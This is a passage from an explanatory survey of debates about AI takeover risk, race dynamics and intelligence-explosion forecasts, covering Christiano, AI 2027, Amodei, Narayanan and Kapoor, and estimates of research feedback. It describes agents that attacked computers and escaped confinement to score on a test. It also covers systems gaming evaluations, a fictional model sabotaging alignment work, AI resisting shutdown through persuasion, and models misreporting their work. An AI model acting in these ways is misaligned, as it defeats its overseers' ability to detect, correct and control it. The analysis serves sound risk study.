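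In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi (2026), accepts Christiano's reasoning but expects others to doubt this step in particular, and he lists ways the story could end better. The system might collect its reward and take no further interest, it might judge the attempt too risky, or people might notice while they could still repair the damage.

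Christiano can answer that companies will run a great many systems, and that one of them carrying on might be enough. But the Hugging Face agents attacked computers to score well on a particular test. That is good evidence that systems will cheat for a score, and much weaker evidence that they will go on to seize whatever they need to protect the score forever.

### What AI systems would have on their side

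In his second lecture, Christiano argued that AI systems trying to overpower human institutions might soon succeed. If progress since 2018 is a guide, he said, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports these claims and his list of the systems' advantages, all of which their numbers and speed would strengthen.

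Christiano said current AI systems are already adept at complex cyberattacks on businesses and governments, and systems that control other people's computers can also access their money and secrets.

The systems could also use politics and persuasion. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that an AI system could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals". The system would not have to convince everyone, because people already disagree about AI and some would find it a useful ally.

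Drones and robots would let the systems act physically. The systems might not need to build an army if they could take over machines people had already built. They might also develop new kinds of weapons. These physical advantages are harder to assess than hacking because they depend on how many robots and automated factories exist by then.

Christiano's account of how AI would get into this position has changed. In 2023 he described a future in which people had already handed most work to AI systems, which ran the warehouses, factories and data centres, wrote nearly all the code, made most financial trades and would fight any war. They also did most of the monitoring of other AI systems, since humans could no longer keep up. He thought it quite likely, even in his optimistic futures, that such systems could disempower humanity if they all wanted to, so the danger depended on whether they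 would want to. Developers would have trained many of them in similar ways, so they might fail in similar ways and at the same time, including the ones that were supposed to raise the alarm.

By 2026 Christiano was worried that there might not be time for any of that. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the week after the lectures, summarises his view that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could, through automated AI research, become more than humans could compete with or control. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports some of his evidence. On a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, the share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen in a year from under 2 percent to about 40 percent. He had also come to think it more likely that AI progress would keep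 accelerating, raising his estimate from one half to about two thirds in two months, though he has low confidence in the data behind the change.

In 2014 Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its abilities jumped very fast. He now thinks there is a serious chance of such a jump.

### Why switching them off is harder than it sounds

People would first have to notice that something was wrong. Christiano said in his third lecture that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they predict the evaluator wants. Developers may therefore see good behaviour in every test and still not know what a system would do outside one. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that he also expects large parts of AI development to become so hard to follow that humans will depend on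 other AI systems to check the work.

They would then have to find every copy. Russell told ERR Novaator that nobody can simply pull the plug on a clever AI system, so a working off switch would need a cryptographic stop code that the system could not crack, alter or leave out when it copied itself.

Even if people could find every copy, they might not agree to shut them all down. In the world Christiano described in 2023, AI systems ran much of the critical infrastructure, so a government that turned them off would also shut down its own data centres and factories. In his 2026 lectures he added that the AI systems could confuse people about what was happening. If a government took drastic steps to regain control, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or the technology companies were abusing it. Some people would then resist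 the shutdown in good faith.

All this could happen quickly. Christiano described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, which may be less time than governments need to agree that there is a problem. Gibbs quotes him as saying, "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough."

### The coin flip

Christiano said the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI "as quickly as we can in the easiest way we can". This is his best-known estimate, and some reports, including El Diario de Sonora's, left out the condition. He hopes the real probability is much lower because he doesn't expect people to build AI that way, but he still thinks the risk is "exceptionally high" with realistic policies.

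Before giving this estimate, he warned his audience not to put much weight on any such figure. He said that nobody has a quantitative model of AI takeover or a class of similar past events to count, and that "any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion."

His other numbers have the same weakness. In September 2026, according to a Gizmodo report that Infobae cites, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. In November he told Patel that takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that the risk would be significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence, the two full-speed figures imply that its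 arrival within a year would carry a takeover risk above 30 percent.

The rise from 4 to around 10 percent may reflect new evidence, since he says October's advances in mathematics and new data on AI research changed his mind. It may also reflect differences in wording, or how unstable such guesses are. Either way, he is much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares, and he thinks what people do now could greatly change the result.

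### Why a race makes it worse

People who hold the extinction view think competition leaves too little time for safety work. Christiano described a "race to the bottom among AI developers", in which each company carries on because another would if it stopped. Such a race is particularly dangerous if the warning signs are unclear. Holden Karnofsky argues in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, published on Cold Takes, that AI systems could hide the risk by deceiving people. Any warning signs people did see would be confusing, and companies would have strong incentives to keep deploying anyway. A developer in a close race might explain away an ambiguous sign that it could have investigated with more time.

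Racing also makes it harder to stop later. Christiano told Patel that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back for safety reasons, there was a good chance that somebody would steal it or the methods for building it. He therefore wants AI companies to pause their work on better algorithms until they can protect what they have. He particularly fears that an adversary will get the technology before the United States decides that going further is unsafe. The United States would then have to continue with something it thought dangerous, or stop while the adversary went on. Gibbs reports that Christiano considers this among the most likely ways for things to go extremely badly.

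Aschenbrenner shares this fear of theft and concludes that America must stay ahead, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can win by building superintelligence first. The dominance view assumes that the winner's superintelligence would do what the winner wants, and they think no one can build that with present methods. In their view, a state that built one a year before its rivals would only make everyone die sooner. Being more careful than its rivals would not save it either, because they think alignment needs a far deeper understanding than anyone could gain in a lead of a year or two.

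Christiano doesn't go that far, and he also sees risks in refusing to use AI while other countries use it. But he has no solution for a state that wants to win. Patel summarises him as thinking that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano expects RLHF, his own invention, to break down at some point, and puts his research centre's chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50. The remaining hope is that AI systems will work out how to align their successors during the intelligence explosion, which is also Aschenbrenner's plan. For now, Christiano would stop training bigger and smarter models until developers can slow down when they need to.

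## Views that accept both dangers, and views that accept neither

Christiano fears both that people will lose control of AI and that an adversary will get it first. The two fears are compatible. If keeping control takes time, a careful developer might end up ruling the world and a hurried one might get everybody killed, and neither could be sure beforehand whether it had taken enough time. Other people reject both fears, mostly because they doubt that AI will become so powerful so soon, or that intelligence alone gives that much power.

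### One vote and two endings

*AI 2027* is the best-known story that contains both dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and the Chinese company DeepCent follows about two months behind. By September OpenBrain depends on a system called Agent-4 for its research and cybersecurity. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise ought to make a system worse, so Agent-4 may have been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about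 AI takeover and deception when its tasks give it no reason to.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and build a weaker system that people can understand. Somebody leaks their memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. The evidence is circumstantial, and a pause could give China the lead, "and with it, control over the future". The story branches depending on what the committee decides.

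In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining removes the warning signs but doesn't change the system's aims. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice and reject a Chinese offer to pause because they think they are winning. Once there are enough robots for the AI to do without people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

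In the slowdown ending, the company goes back to a less capable model. The government combines the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers, who switch to a design that keeps the system's reasoning readable, so they can catch misalignment as it emerges. They eventually build a superintelligence that is loyal to a small committee of company leaders and officials. By then China also has a superintelligence, which is misaligned but weaker, and the American side secures its cooperation by offering it resources in deep space. The committee has the power to do whatever it likes with the world, and happens to use that power mostly well.

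Both endings start from the same evidence and the same Chinese threat. They differ in whether the people in charge use their small lead to find out what goals their system has. Fear of Chinese dominance pushes the committee towards the ending in which everyone dies, while the other ending leaves a handful of people with nobody to stop them.

*AI 2027* is so detailed that it will be wrong in most of its particulars, and it can't show how likely either ending is. The race ending came first, and the more hopeful slowdown ending was then written from roughly the same premises. The slowdown ending requires alignment breakthroughs within months, which Yudkowsky and Soares would call a fantasy. *AI 2027* states that this ending is not a recommendation.

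### What its authors say now

Kokotajlo still holds both views. In a September 2026 post, he wrote that companies cannot control even today's AI and that, if they did control superintelligence, they would create "the most intense concentration of power in human history". CBS News quotes the post in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

In July 2026 his team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they think should happen instead. In Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's summary, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, each checks that the other complies, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The years before then are spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that several companies in several countries would scale up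 slowly together. The slower pace is meant to prevent loss of control, and having several developers is meant to keep any one from dominating.

The team's forecasts have moved later and then earlier again. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely date, although their medians were later. Around the start of 2026 they put fully automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a Guardian report. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) were moving their forecasts earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI system that a company would value more than all its human software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

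Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

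The main reason was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. They then extended recent trends in several ways. A simple projection of AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027, while a projection based on staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.

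These methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on one company's data, some of which comes from staff describing their own productivity. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent and worries that others are overreacting. But he also thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no serious chance.

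### Amodei keeps the race and adds a brake

In 2024 and early 2025, Amodei hoped that democracies would turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage. In January 2026 he still wanted them to outpace autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. By September he was arguing that the whole industry had to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

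His first reason is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. His second is the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

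Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to scheme or deceive, so they could have taught researchers little about systems that do. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Christiano earlier took the same side against Yudkowsky, arguing that weaker systems can teach people how to handle stronger ones.

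He proposes that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime, so he also wants tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft.

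In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So he still has the same reason for racing, but he now thinks it is better to use some of the lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped a leader would.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer absurd. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon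 and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

Häggström assumes that six more generations of models remain once self-improvement takes off, which he admits is optimistic. Over six generations, the voluntary step's 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, well short of the time Amodei says would make a large difference. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half, which is close to that time, so the law might be enough by Amodei's standard.

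### Wang's warning about a handover

Alexandr Wang has also changed his emphasis. In March 2025, when he ran the data-labelling company Scale AI, he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, which proposes that states deter one another from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence. He now leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory. On 22 November 2026 he wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a system a thousand times more capable than they are.

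The occasion was a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. A mathematician at Anthropic said he had found the proof with Claude. Wang reasons that AI will soon be able to do AI research, because that research is much less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), Wang thinks the remaining gaps are no longer in intelligence but in "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

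The proof has passed several computer checks, and The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* cites a Scientific American report that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. But success in mathematics is weaker evidence about other fields than Wang suggests, because a mathematician can check each step of a proof, while a researcher choosing between experiments may wait months to learn whether the choice was good.

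Wang criticises people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and see making it safe as the only problem. He is vaguer about what to do instead, whereas Amodei has at least named a sacrifice that outsiders can measure. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley quoted by Common Dreams, points out that Wang never says Meta will slow down or that the government should make it do so. In a follow-up post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang replied that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that Mark Zuckerberg wants AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to improve AI.

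### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against both fears in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to describe technologies like electricity and the internet, which changed most of life, but over decades and with people still in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting organisations to change how they work. The last step is usually the slowest. When electric motors arrived, factory owners first swapped their steam engine for one large motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around small motors on separate machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially in places such as hospitals, where mistakes can kill.

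They also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but are vastly more powerful, because they have better tools and institutions. AI is one of those tools, so the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI. If this is right, a country with the best model has no decisive advantage until its army and industry have learned to use it, and by then its rivals may have caught up.

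Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI mainly through ordinary engineering, rather than by giving it the right aims. Operators can limit what a system has access to, monitor it and cut it off automatically when it misbehaves. A system would have to prove reliable on low-stakes tasks before anyone gave it high-stakes ones, so they think a badly misaligned system would fail long before it was dangerous. The usual reply is that a capable system could deliberately behave well on low-stakes tasks until it was given high-stakes ones.

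Several results from 2026 count against Narayanan and Kapoor. They warned that AI does better on exams than in real jobs, but it has since improved sharply on the test of freelance jobs that Christiano cites. The Hugging Face agents broke out of the kind of confinement that the two recommend. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had confined the agents badly and that nobody was hurt. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research is harder for them to answer, because a company can adopt its own model at once, without waiting for customers or regulators.

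Their claim about the wider economy has held up better. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted by Antena 3, thinks people are beginning to realise how much the inertia of the real world will delay complete social change. Wang lists roughly the same remaining obstacles as Narayanan and Kapoor would, but he thinks AI will soon overcome them, while they think overcoming them is most of the work.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with Kokotajlo and his colleagues in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI would be a mostly normal technology until somebody built strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived soon. This narrows their disagreement to whether such a system is coming soon and whether it could gain power faster than institutions usually grant it.

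Some people who doubt superintelligence still worry about AI. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist quoted by Common Dreams, says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and that the danger is "technofascists" using the AI that already exists.

### LeCun's doubts about language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the industry is improving the wrong kind of machine. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of a text, and LeCun argues that this cannot give them an adequate model of the physical world. He often points out that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about fifty times as much data as the text used to train a large language model in 2024. He wants systems that learn from video and predict the important features of what happens next instead of every detail.

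He has also offered a mathematical argument. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens less than once in 20,000 attempts.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that models cannot recover from a mistake no longer holds. Current models check their work, backtrack, and finish tasks that take skilled people many hours. LeCun also said in 2022 that no model trained on text, however large, would learn that an object resting on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. His claim that robots need a different kind of learning is still open, because a proof in number theory doesn't show whether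 a machine can learn to clear a kitchen as quickly as a teenager.

LeCun rejects the extinction view for a separate reason. He thinks the desire to dominate is a product of human evolution and has nothing to do with intelligence, so engineers can build capable machines without it. This addresses the fear that AI would crave power, but not instrumental convergence, in which a system resists people only because they are in the way of some other aim.

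Other sceptics expect progress to take longer. In September 2026 Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that AI systems were "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected AI to take years, if not decades, to match them.

### Four ways for humanity to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, organises these disagreements around an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one premise is false, and the paper identifies four main ways that could happen.

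- Technical plateau: the science turns out to be too hard.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying people.
- Oversight: some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Any one of these is enough, but Cappelen and his colleagues raise a difficulty for each. So much money and talent is going into AI that a plateau would be surprising. A ban needs the whole world to agree, though each country would gain from cheating. Powerful systems are likely to conflict with people over resources and over people's plans to control them. Oversight has to keep getting more reliable as the systems become more powerful, with no obvious end.

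The overall risk is the chance that all four fail. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the chances that each one works, given that those before it have failed, the risk is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄). The table applies this formula to three invented people.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
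| Doubts that AI will get far | 90% | 20% | 70% | 70% | 0.7% |
| Expects control to fail | 5% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 84% |

Someone who gives all four the same chance of working would have to put it at about 82 percent to get the risk below one in a thousand. Cappelen and his colleagues therefore argue that ruling out any significant risk takes unreasonable confidence. The weak point is that each chance has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If alignment fails because a system has learned to hide its goals, oversight will probably fail as well, and anyone who estimates the two separately will underestimate the risk.

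People should also act differently depending on which story they find most plausible. Those who rely on oversight should try hard to prevent accidents, while those who rely on a ban should be ready to use any accidents that happen to win support for one. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

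Cappelen and his colleagues count near-extinction and a loss of meaningful choice as destruction. They do not count a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people much of their private freedom. People who hold the extinction view would usually call such a world disempowerment, so their estimates cover more outcomes and should be higher.

### What experts say when asked

Survey estimates of such numbers can depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results. One group of respondents gave even odds that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group, asked when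 machines could do every occupation, gave even odds by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap comes mostly from the wording.

The questions about extinction had the same problem. Asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", respondents gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of about 16 percent. The mean was so much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Another group was asked how likely it was that an inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10 percent, although this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Few of these researchers study AI risk, and they answered before nearly everything that changed Amodei's mind.

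In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to an event with no precedent. Experts know the technology better, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to specialise in its risks.

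To find out why such people disagree, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for weeks of reading and discussion. Afterwards, the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Each side could explain the other's arguments, so the gap did not come from misunderstanding. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause very bad outcomes within a thousand years. The worried group put the chance at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. The sceptics mostly thought that change would be slower and that people would have time to respond.

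The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' views closer together. The best it found was an independent test showing that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning the result would be expected to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

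## Would a small lead in AI grow until no rival could catch up?

The dominance view requires that the leader pull away from its rivals, and fast progress alone doesn't guarantee that. Amadori and colleagues describe a strong form of the claim, in which any gap between the leader and the others "could only grow over time" once AI systems do the research. Whether that is right depends mostly on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and on how easily rivals can copy the improvements.

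### The feedback loop in one number

If AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips, and they find a way to do the same work with half the computing, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues make the same kind of estimate as Aschenbrenner. They find that OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million AI researchers if expert-level AI needs no more computing than today's systems, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

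A larger staff finds improvements faster, but people find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Researchers compare these two effects using r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research effort to date doubles. Doubled quality means that the same chips can do twice as much research.

If r is 2, quality doubles twice each time total research doubles. Each doubling of quality therefore requires total research to grow by a factor of the square root of 2, about 1.4, and needs about 1.4 times as much new work as the doubling before. But the staff is twice as large by then, so the work takes only about 0.7 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays steady if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

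Good's intelligence explosion is not certain, even if AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than the systems' ability to find them.

Now suppose the leader's first doubling takes four months, and a rival starts four months after the leader with the same initial software, the same number of chips and the same r. The leader's software is then twice as good as the rival's. The table shows how the lead changes from there.

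| r | Leader's seventh doubling takes | All seven take | Lead after three doublings | Lead after seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 24 months | 81 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 4 months | 28 months | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 20 months | 2.4 times | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 2 weeks | 12 months | 3.3 times | 19 times |

So the gap grows only if r is above 1, and it grows slowly unless r is well above 1. With r at 2, the formula makes the leader's software infinitely good within fourteen months. That can't happen, so something the formula leaves out must slow progress first.

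### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures effort by the staff of leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. It pools several estimates of how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient and gets about 2.5-fold a year. Because the two rates are nearly equal, its estimate of r is just above 1, at 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52.

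He also collects earlier estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in work for the research group Forethought, put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden got 1.2 from data on computer vision. At the research institute Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 for chess programs, while Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill got 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. In the example above, the leader's twofold advantage would grow to about 2.5 times after seven doublings if r were 1.07, and to about 16 times if r were 1.89. The dominance view is therefore much more plausible if the estimate for language models is right than if Tadepalli's is.

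All of these numbers are uncertain. Chan and colleagues warn that companies were adding chips very quickly during the years the data cover, so some progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from more computing, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published in a field, so their result depends on where they drew the field's boundaries. The models used for these estimates also come from economics, where growth of a few percent a year is normal, so they may fail when the research staff grows a hundredfold.

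Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate that progress would become ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation. But the averages they use imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is surprising because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the rate, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years with the same r.

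Tadepalli thinks r is incomplete, because a model with only one measure of quality implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates efficiency, which lets a company run more AI researchers, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, since with efficiency alone a huge number of AI researchers would be left waiting for people to do the remaining tasks, and with capability alone the same chips would be spread over more and more tasks.

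He estimates that capability has improved well beyond what an explosion requires, and that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. In 200,000 runs with random values for the uncertain inputs, an explosion followed 49 percent of the time. He says the data are too noisy to treat this figure as a probability. An explosion never happened in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

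Rendall and colleagues name the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) as possibly one of the two strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues that people who predict such extraordinary growth need very good evidence and don't have it. He argues that ideas usually become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. He adds that vast increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, for instance in chess.

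The last of these points is weaker than it sounds. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that the same progress in computer chess looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's other points are the reasons r might be below 1, and the estimates so far neither confirm them nor rule them out.

### Chips and the time each step takes

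AI researchers would also have to share chips for their experiments, which Aschenbrenner called probably the most important bottleneck.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to examine whether a shortage of computing power would stop an explosion. Its main estimate is that researchers' work can largely replace computing, so a shortage would not stop one. But if new ideas have to be tested on models of the largest size, a shortage could. Better algorithms alone would not remove this limit, because they would also make the largest models more powerful, and the tests would have to keep up. Supporters of the explosion theory reply that researchers already use small models to predict how large ones will perform, and that AI could improve these predictions. Nobody outside the companies has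 enough data to settle this.

A shortage of chips would slow the leader but might also protect its lead. In the table, both sides have the same number of chips. Suppose instead that r is 1, both sides start with equally good software, and the rival has a fifth as many chips, roughly China's position relative to the United States in the figures Segal gives for May 2025. The leader's software still doubles every four months, but the rival's takes 20 months. By the time the rival finishes its first doubling, the leader has finished its fifth and is 16 times ahead. A country with far more computing could therefore pull away without any explosion, as long as it used its chips and its rival could neither copy its methods nor build more chips.

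Ord focuses on generation time, his term for how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Many models of an explosion treat progress as continuous, so improvements can compound every instant. In practice, an AI system has to design a change, test it and often train a new model before anyone benefits. Ord proves that if no trip can take less than some minimum time, software cannot become infinitely good by any fixed date, however large each improvement is.

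Growth could still be extremely fast. Ord expects the pace to rise as machines replace people, then settle at a much faster but steady rate, and finally level off as AI nears some limit. If software went from doubling every four months to doubling every month, a rival four months behind the leader would be behind by a factor of 16 instead of 2. But the rival would still reach the limit four months after the leader, unless the leader had used its advantage to stop it or the two faced different limits.

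Training a new generation of a leading model can still take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, whereas software doubles in two weeks in the table's bottom row. Companies can improve a model without training a new one from scratch, but nobody knows how much they could improve it this way. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, although he takes the possibility seriously enough to study how companies might restrain one.

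### What AI companies' own research shows

The calculations with r assume that AI does all the research, which is not yet true at any company. To estimate how close it is, Anthropic divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how much of each AI now does. Chan and colleagues report that the share AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks are left, and Tadepalli could not use the data in his model.

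The tasks AI cannot do limit how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. These figures leave out the help AI gives people with tasks it cannot do alone, but they show why a company could automate most of its research and still see modest gains, then speed up sharply as AI took over the last few tasks.

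Chan and colleagues cite other evidence that is also mixed. AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety problem, and in some situations they are better at predicting which research ideas will work. One automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Models also cheat and misreport their work, so people have to spend time checking it.

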